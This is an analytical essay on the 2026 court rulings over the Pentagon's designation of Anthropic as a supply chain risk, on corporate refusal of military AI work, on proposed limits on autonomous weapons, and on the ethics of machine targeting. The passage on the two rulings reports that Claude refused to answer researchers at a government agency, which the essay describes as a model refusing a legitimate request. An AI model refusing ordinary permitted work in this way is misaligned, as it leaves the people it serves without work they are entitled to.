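Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the two designations fell under different courts' jurisdiction. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and issued a final ruling against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought the department had misunderstood how Claude worked, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

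Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. She objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from every company that sells to the armed forces.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US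 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they thought these did not matter under this law.

The two courts also viewed similar incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had described what appears to be the same refusal as a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that, before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the operation.

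The incidents show that a model can refuse a legitimate request, but they give little support to the fear that Anthropic would disable Claude in combat. The Washington court asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and where the law was unclear, it sided with the government because national security was involved. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

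The majority's reading could apply to far more companies than Anthropic. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. If such training can count as manipulation, the department could probably exclude any of these developers after a dispute over terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

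### The position in November 2026

Neither ruling had settled the dispute by late November. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and could stop contractors from using it in department work. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's other business with those contractors and with the rest of the government, though the government's appeal of her earlier order was still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

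The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government argued the case raised no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

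Congress might change the law first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account on the forum LessWrong, mentions a provision in a defence bill that would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A forum post is weak evidence of what a bill contains, and the bill could change before it passes.

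### Can refusal make skill scarce?

The practical argument for refusing is that armed forces depend on a limited number of people and companies. This argument is weakest for small systems such as the drone's seeker, because many ordinary engineers can train a recognition model. But even the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, according to the estimate used in the draft treaty on superintelligence. If 95% of them refused, the remaining 250 would be enough for 25 teams of ten.

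Only a handful of companies make the most capable general-purpose models, so a single refusal removes a large share of the supply. Suppose five companies could each provide a suitable model, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so an army would find a supplier about two times in three. If each has a 95% chance of refusing, all five refuse about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an army could still find a supplier even if most companies refuse.

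In practice, companies do not decide independently. An industry norm could lead them to refuse together, and there were some signs of one in 2026. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although OpenAI had just taken a contract that Anthropic would not accept. Fear of punishment could also lead companies to give in together. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its agreement with the Pentagon. In its request for a rehearing, it warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

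Refusal also restricts only countries where people are free to refuse. A Chinese company would find it much harder to defy its government in public, so a norm of refusal among American companies might leave the United States with worse tools without affecting China's. Google's executives used a version of this argument in 2025. The argument is stronger against refusing all military work than against Anthropic's two restrictions. If Claude really was too unreliable to select targets alone, the armed forces lost little by not being able to use it for that.

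### Should a company be able to refuse?

A serious objection in principle is that voters elect governments, not chief executives, to make decisions about war. If companies could decide which operations an army may conduct, they could use that power for commercial or political reasons as easily as for humane ones, and the public could not vote them out.

Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. When a company declines to sell its product for a certain use, the government is still free to buy another or build its own. Scientists who signed the SDI pledge did not stop Reagan from pursuing missile defence, and nobody seriously proposed conscripting them. A company with no competitors would have much more power over policy, but Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

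The argument for deferring to elected government is also weaker when the legislature has not decided the question. Congress had not approved the use of language models in autonomous weapons. The "any lawful use" rule came from a memo by Hegseth, an appointed official, though he answers to an elected president. If Congress passed the reported clause, elected politicians would have decided that companies may refuse such terms without being treated as a security risk.

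### Whether refusal stopped research, moved it or changed its terms

Project Maven is the clearest case of research moving elsewhere, because other contractors continued the same project. The scientists who signed the pledge against SDI work mostly left it to laboratories and companies that were already doing it. The refusal by Japan's universities came as close as any of these to stopping military research, since they did less of it for some years, but the defense ministry could spend its money elsewhere.

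Narrow demands did more to change terms. KAIST made the promise the boycotters wanted, probably because the promise required little of it and the boycott was damaging. Anthropic kept its two restrictions in force with the department until the dispute, and OpenAI's contract also addressed autonomous weapons, in weaker language. OpenAI might have obtained that clause even without Anthropic's refusal, since it had its own reasons to reassure its staff.

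Terms are only useful if the customer keeps them. Meta's licence did not stop researchers linked to China's army from building ChatBIT. Anthropic was in a much better position because it had a known customer and a signed contract, but it could not read the department's prompts to Claude. Even if Hegseth had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic would have had no direct way to check whether the department was obeying them.

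## Where have lines been proposed instead?

The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon depends on law, regulation and department policy. The main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, does not forbid any weapon. Campaigners, the ICRC and other governments have proposed stricter lines. Some depend on how much control a person keeps, others on the kind of weapon, what it attacks, or whether an army is building it or using it. Nearly all concern autonomous weapons rather than military AI as a whole, although some governments have separately promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.

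### Control or judgment

The British organisation Article 36, named after the rule on weapon reviews, proposed in a 2013 paper about British policy that people should have "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. According to its later papers, hardly anyone thinks a machine should use force with no human control at all, but a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else about the target, has very little control. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out this token control.

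In 2016 the organisation listed its requirements for meaningful control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the weapon, the result they want and the surroundings. Someone must make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the outcome. A commander could exercise much of this control before launch, for example by choosing a small area that contains only enemy equipment, and no one would have to approve each shot.

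The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement, because a commander who studies the area, decides that the risk is acceptable and launches a weapon has exercised judgment even if nobody can call the weapon back.

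Nobody has agreed on how to measure either "meaningful human control" or the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that in 2016 American diplomats described their phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. It finds "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. But the ambiguity matters less in a treaty, where other parties could challenge an army's interpretation, than in a directive that the Pentagon interprets for itself.

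### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon first issued the directive on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that, contrary to a common assumption, the directive did not require a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack) and that the phrase never appeared in department policy.

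The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, but explicitly includes weapons with an override that lets an operator stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

Even this careful definition leaves hard cases. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

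Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before "formal development" and again before fielding, i.e. before troops receive them for operational use. The officials must check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for more input;
- its design takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets;
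- engineers have planned realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to fool it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

If the officials refuse, the armed forces may not develop or field the weapon. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships by destroying incoming missiles. In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment.

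Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that exemption. An army could, without senior review, give a supply-carrying robot dog an automatic cannon for self-defence and then send it near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside even though the exemption doesn't cover attacks on people.

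In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Asked again in January 2023, the department would not comment on specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever stopped one. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy in 2023, said the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He added that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments.

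Mary Wareham, a founder of the campaign against autonomous weapons, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". That is a little harsh, because an official who has to certify that a weapon will stay within a set time and area has a reason to reject one that won't. But the directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in American drone strikes.

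### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims mainly to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published update.

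Other documents suggest that the Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing the change. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is current practice, the 2023 directive does not make it permanent.

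A rule that requires review also needs people to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The auditor questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09.

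### Banning a kind of weapon

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including those with human oversight so limited that the weapon effectively acts alone. The ban would apply at a much earlier stage than the Pentagon's reviews, but still only from development onward. For researchers, the report recommended a professional code of conduct.

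The AI researchers who signed the 2015 open letter asked for a narrower ban, on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their example was armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets people choose. The word "offensive" presumably exempts the guns that protect ships from missiles, but it is a poor way to sort weapons, because a country under invasion might use the same quadcopter to defend a village. The researchers also did not say whether the ban would begin at development or use.

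Human Rights Watch used to ask only for a ban on autonomous weapons, but by 2023 it was urging the United States to work for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" them, which is close to what the ICRC proposes.

### What the weapon attacks, and how predictably

In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted states to limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off.

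In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC accepted the GGE's draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. It wanted to add a ban on targeting humans "directly" and a rule limiting the remaining weapons to objectives that are military "by nature". Both rules depend on the quoted words.

A weapon that recognises tanks will kill their crews, but it doesn't target them "directly", because its profile describes a vehicle. The words "by nature" exclude objects that are only sometimes military. Under IHL, a commander who knows that an ordinary lorry is carrying ammunition may order an attack on it. The ICRC's rule would bar any autonomous weapon from attacking the same lorry, because it looks no different when it is carrying flour.

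Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people, and in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) it criticizes the Geneva draft for not addressing them. The group worries that diplomats have become so focused on compliance with existing law that they may neglect meaningful human control. A rule about targets can't replace one about control, because a munition that attacks only tanks could still roam for days, long after its commander's information about the area was out of date.

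### Allowed to build, forbidden to use

China told the GGE in April 2018 that it would support a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. An army could therefore build and store these weapons, ready to use if it decided to break the ban.

China also defined these weapons very narrowly. In a working paper that month it gave five features:

- the weapon is lethal;
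- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Acceptable ones would always remain under human control, and people could suspend them at any time. These categories leave a large gap. For example, a weapon that can't be recalled, but doesn't learn and attacks only one kind of object, fits neither category because it lacks some of the unacceptable features and doesn't meet the requirements for acceptable weapons.

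If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the proposal would require China to give up almost nothing. IHL already bans weapons that kill indiscriminately, and no general would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that might attack his own troops.

### The two-tier approach

The two-tier approach combines several of these lines by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Governments that support it disagree about which weapons to prohibit. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other autonomous weapons so that armies could use them lawfully. The ICRC's prohibitions go much further because they include autonomous weapons that target people, even when an army uses them within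 a responsible chain of command.

Having two tiers can help states agree on a broad definition of autonomous weapons. If the only rule is a ban, broadening the definition outlaws more existing weapons, so governments that own ship-defence guns will insist on a narrow one. With two tiers, they can accept that these guns are autonomous and still keep them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, urged states to keep the definition broad and not to restrict it further before treaty negotiations began. But states would still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit, which may be just as hard.

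### One munition under every line

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that nobody can contact after launch. For 30 minutes, it searches a 10-by-10-kilometre area for radar pulses and compares them with the stored signature of one type of air-defence radar. It dives into the first radar that matches. If it finds none, it crashes in an empty field.

One such weapon, Israel's Harpy drone, has been able to find and attack radars since the early 1990s. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a more recent weapon, Russia's V2U, as an autonomous loitering munition. The V2U can reportedly use AI to choose its own targets.

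Under Directive 3000.09, the radar-hunting munition would need both senior reviews, because its stored signature describes a type of target and not a specific group of targets. It might well pass them, since it would operate for a limited time in a limited area. The same munition could count as semi-autonomous and skip the reviews if intelligence officers had found one particular radar and the crew launched the munition so that it would probably meet no other.

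Whether a person has meaningful control depends on what counts as an "individual attack". A commander who knows the area well may have enough control if the attack is the launch, but has too little if it is the final dive, because he doesn't know which radar the munition will hit or whether an ambulance has parked beside it. None of these proposals sets a maximum area or duration that would settle the matter.

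Human Rights Watch's 2012 wording would appear to ban the munition, because it chooses its target without supervision. But in 2015, when the Harpy was about 20 years old, Human Rights Watch still described fully autonomous weapons as future weapons, so it may not have had simple radar hunters in mind. The ICRC would not prohibit the munition, because an air-defence radar is military by nature and a fixed signature is fairly predictable, but the ICRC would probably object that nobody can switch the munition off. China's definition would not cover the munition, because it doesn't learn and doesn't attack regardless of target.

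If the munition also had a radio link and an operator who could veto each dive, it would still be autonomous under the directive, which counts weapons with an override. But the veto might free it from senior review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, and an army could argue that destroying an air-defence radar defends its drones.

The veto matters more under the lines about control, provided the operator has time to use it. If the munition alerts the operator 40 seconds before impact, and checking a map and a camera image takes 15 seconds, an operator with one munition has plenty of time. An operator watching ten munitions that all find radars at once has only four seconds for each. Human Rights Watch would probably treat that as no supervision, and it would hardly meet Article 36's condition of timely human judgement.

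The final variant again has no operator, and it uses a camera to look for people carrying rifles instead of looking for a radar signature. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would prohibit this munition even if an operator could veto its attacks. The directive would require both reviews, as it would for the radar hunter. The seven European governments would probably regulate it, because a commander launched it within set limits. China's definition might still not cover it, because the munition doesn't learn and attacks only people who match a profile.

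The change of target also makes the munition less predictable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the area contains 50 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, and the camera flags 95% of the soldiers and 1% of the civilians. It would flag about 48 soldiers and 20 civilians, so roughly three in ten matches would be civilians. If a radar-hunting munition had the same error rates among three military radars and one civilian one, well under 1% of its matches would be civilian. A weapon could therefore pass the ICRC's test of predictability against radars but fail it against people, even with equally accurate sensors.

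| Line | Radar hunter, no contact after launch | Radar hunter, operator can veto | People hunter, no contact after launch | Earliest stage it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36, 2013) | Depends on whether the "attack" is the launch or the dive | Allowed if the operator has enough time and information | Probably forbidden | Not fixed |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Two senior reviews | Two senior reviews, or possibly exempt | Two senior reviews | Formal development |
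| Human Rights Watch (2012) | Forbidden by its wording | Allowed if supervision is real | Forbidden | Development |
| Open letter (2015) | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Not stated |
| ICRC (2021 and 2026) | Restricted, and probably needs an operator | Allowed within limits | Forbidden | Design of the weapon |
| China (2018) | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Use |
| Seven European governments (2022) | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Probably allowed within limits | Not research |

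The proposals differ most on weapons that hunt people, and requiring a human veto would not resolve the difference. Governments that say they support human control could therefore sign the same general statement and still buy different weapons.

### What the lines mean for research

None of the lines in the table bans research, though Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum on blinding lasers proposed banning research tied specifically to fully autonomous weapons.

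The lines could still affect what researchers study. A ban on targeting people would make a seeker that recognises riflemen harder to sell, though exporters could look for buyers outside the treaty. Rules about control create a need for research, because an army that must show its weapon is predictable needs better tests, and an operator with a few seconds to veto an attack needs a clearer screen. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. That research would help an army satisfy the directive's reviewers, but would also make it more willing to let weapons operate alone.

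China's line would affect research least, because it leaves armies free to develop whatever they like. The American directive applies earlier, but still only after development in the ordinary sense has begun. A military laboratory could build an experimental version of the people hunter and fly it over a test range before any of the three officials had to approve it.

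## What are the reasons for and against forbidding machines to decide to kill?

Some supporters of these lines think that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. Others fear that such machines would harm civilians or threaten peace. Opponents answer that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that armies need them where a person would be too slow or out of contact. The reasons a government accepts matter, because a machine that spares enough civilians to satisfy one critic might not satisfy another who objects to any machine making the decision.

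"Decide" is a loose word here. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cautioned that a robot's autonomy is nothing like free will. A weapon's seeker decides to kill only in the sense that its software, not a person, determines which object the weapon hits.

### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to take that life. He compares war to the courts. A program that matched a good jury's verdicts would still deny defendants a fair trial, because they have a right to put their case to someone who can understand it and ask whether the rule fits. Likewise, he thinks no level of accuracy would entitle a machine to kill without human review. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as wanting a prohibition to preserve "human morality, dignity,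 justice, and law".

Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Human Rights Watch says that the machines' algorithms "reduce people to data points".

But an artillery shell can't understand what a life is either. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2016 that using autonomous weapons, unlike using accepted weapons, fails to show respect for enemy soldiers or even shows them disrespect. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference "illusory". A gunner who fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the particular soldiers there, and few people think this alone makes artillery immoral.

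Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person has at least chosen where and when to fire the barrage, with some idea of who is there. Someone who lays a mine knows much less about who will step on it, perhaps years later. But a commander who sends the rifleman-hunting munition over an enemy trench for ten minutes knows about as much as the gunner does. So if ordinary artillery is acceptable, the argument supports limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search, but not banning every machine that selects a person. Asaro's stricter demand for a human decision about each life would support such a ban, but it would also rule out much use of artillery.

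The dignity argument is stronger in policing, which Heyns was discussing when he called the use of such machines an "affront to human dignity". Police officers may generally shoot only to stop a serious threat, so they have to judge the particular person in front of them, whereas soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants because they are combatants.

Dignity is also an awkward basis for the ICRC's proposal to forbid autonomous weapons that target people while allowing some that target military objects. A munition that recognises a tank kills the crew without registering them even as data points.

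Campaigners disagree about how much to rely on the argument from human dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges them, in its subtitle, to put dignity first. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, advises them not to rely on it alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise dignity too. Her advice seems sound for anyone who has to persuade a defence ministry, since it already owns artillery, which is open to the same objection.

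### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft's software did this without malfunctioning, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could fairly stand trial when software made the decision.

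The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If the aircraft also learns from experience, it may act in ways they could not predict or control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander who launched the weapon seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and takes responsibility if they do, and Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to today's weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and he might go to prison for a decision he did not make.

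Sparrow last considers whether the machine itself could be held responsible. To punish it, a court would have to be able to make it suffer, in a way that would trouble us if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow concludes that many future weapons will be like child soldiers, too independent for anyone else to answer for them but not developed enough to answer for themselves. He argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, since otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin".

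Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion, that whoever sends out a machine that isn't fit to choose targets is to blame for what it does. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is responsible for the killings they carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent.

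This is a convincing answer to Sparrow's moral argument. A legal problem may remain, because criminal courts usually require proof that a particular commander knew of a risk or should have known. Hollis and Peter Margulies, two legal scholars quoted in Reason's *Killer Robots*, think existing principles are enough to deal with it. Hollis argues that states and their representatives already answer for war crimes by the forces they command, and could answer for their robots in the same way. Heyns noted that engineers can make a robot record everything it does, which would give investigators better evidence than they often get from soldiers.

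Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than its popularity among campaigners suggests. He himself compares existing autonomous weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The radar-hunting weapon in the earlier example matches signals against a fixed signature and has no aims of its own, so the commander who launches it is as responsible as a gunner.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

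Simpson and Müller accept that robots would sometimes kill civilians with nobody at fault. They give the example of a bridge. Engineers build it to withstand certain loads and floods, and an official checks that they have. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, people may die without anyone having done wrong, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". For a robot, it might allow, say, one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants.

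That sounds callous, partly because the drivers who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas the civilians would be living in the country under attack. Simpson and Müller try to show that the risk could still be fair. They adapt an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
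|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is unfair, because it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that robots could resemble policy G. The attacking army's soldiers would be out of danger, and civilians on the other side would be safer too, provided that

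*r*₂ < *r*₁,

where *r*₁ is a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force and *r*₂ is the risk from a force with robots. They also require *r*₂ to be as low as engineers can make it. If robots increased the risk to civilians, using them would be wrong.

This moves the argument from blame to an unsettled question of fact. It also compares only forces that are already fighting. Heyns pointed out that deaths could fall in each conflict and still rise overall if robots made governments readier to fight. To use invented figures, if robots cut civilian deaths per conflict by 30% but led to 50% more conflicts, total civilian deaths would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what they were before, a rise of 5%. Remotely piloted drones create the same temptation to fight, so a ban on autonomy would not remove it.

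### Legal judgement

The rule of proportionality requires a commander to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, though the two have no common unit. Heyns's report to the United Nations describes the rule as largely dependent on subjective estimates and context, and notes that a target's value changes constantly. A bridge matters much more while an enemy column is approaching it than an hour after the column has crossed. An engineer could program a limit, such as two civilian deaths for a bridge, but someone would have to choose the number, and it could be out of date before the weapon arrived.

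Distinction raises similar problems where fighters wear no uniform. A civilian loses protection while he takes a direct part in the fighting, and whether he is doing so may depend on his intentions. A man with a rifle beside a road may be waiting to attack a convoy or guarding his goats.

A military can avoid much of this by using the weapon only where a person can weigh civilian harm against military advantage in advance. If a commander knows that no civilian ships are within range, the expected civilian harm is close to zero and almost any real military advantage will outweigh it. The weapon then has to recognise a warship and stay inside its area, but it doesn't have to do the weighing itself. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) considers the ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in specific settings like this, although he objected to the weapons on other grounds.

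The reply works only as long as the commander's assessment holds. Suppose he sends a munition against a radar because his bombers are due that night, and accepts that a technician living next door may die. If headquarters cancels the raid while the munition is in the air, the same death might be excessive, and nobody can update the munition. Shorter flights reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Even if civilians are kept out of an area, it can still contain soldiers who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to fight, and the law forbids attacking them. Heyns expected robots to have difficulty recognising either. This problem supports the ICRC's distinction between people and objects better than dignity does, because radars and missiles can't surrender. Tanks are a harder case because their crews sometimes do.

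### Stability

Weapons that obey the law in every attack could still make war more likely. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) draws on the Cold War to describe two ways this could happen. In an arms race, each side builds more weapons because the other has. In a crisis, a weapon is destabilising if it gives leaders a reason to attack quickly, before they have collected reliable information and considered their options.

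They expect autonomous weapons to do both. An autonomous drone doesn't have to wait for a signal from its operator, so it should beat a remotely controlled one in a fight, and rivals will hurry to get their own. The parts are cheap. Altmann and Sauer reported in 2017 that the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars. A nuclear weapons programme needs ores and centrifuges, but a crude autonomous weapon might be within reach of a poor state or an armed group. Small drones could also attack in large numbers. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a coordinated swarm of 103.

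A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such weapons could make a crisis more dangerous. A government suspects, with probability *q*, that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss of 40 in the war that follows. If it waits, it loses 100 if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. Striking first is the better choice when

100*q* > 40,

or when *q* is above 40%. Now suppose both sides own swarms that could destroy most of the other's forces on the ground. Striking first costs only 20, so a suspicion of just over 20% is enough, and the government has less time to find out whether its suspicion is right. Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, warns of such "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear powers. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) sees similar risks in a confrontation between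 the United States and Russia.

The same calculation can support deterrence. If each side hides its drones in thousands of scattered containers, a first strike will miss most of them and the other side will retaliate. The loss from striking first might then be 80, and a government would need to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming. Weapons that keep working after their command post is destroyed could also deter an enemy from attacking it. A state that gave up autonomous weapons on its own might invite attack from one that kept them. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to make lethal decisions and would delegate authority only for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the United States might have to reconsider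 if a competitor was "more willing to delegate authority to machines".

Work's point is a good reason not to disarm alone, but it does not show that both sides are safer with the weapons than without them. Deterrence also depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can do, and the quality of a government's software is harder to show a rival than its missiles are. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly article on nuclear stability, accepts that AI may strengthen stability as well as weaken it, but argues that the effect will probably depend as much on what a state believes about AI as on what AI can do.

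Deterrence works by making leaders afraid to attack, so it offers the least protection against accidents. If two swarms patrolling a border mistake each other's movements for an attack, they may exchange fire before any leader decides to attack. Altmann and Sauer note that armed forces already have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer still concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. That judgement is most persuasive for weapons that operate close to an armed rival in peacetime or in a crisis, when war can still be prevented.

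### Might machines behave better than soldiers?

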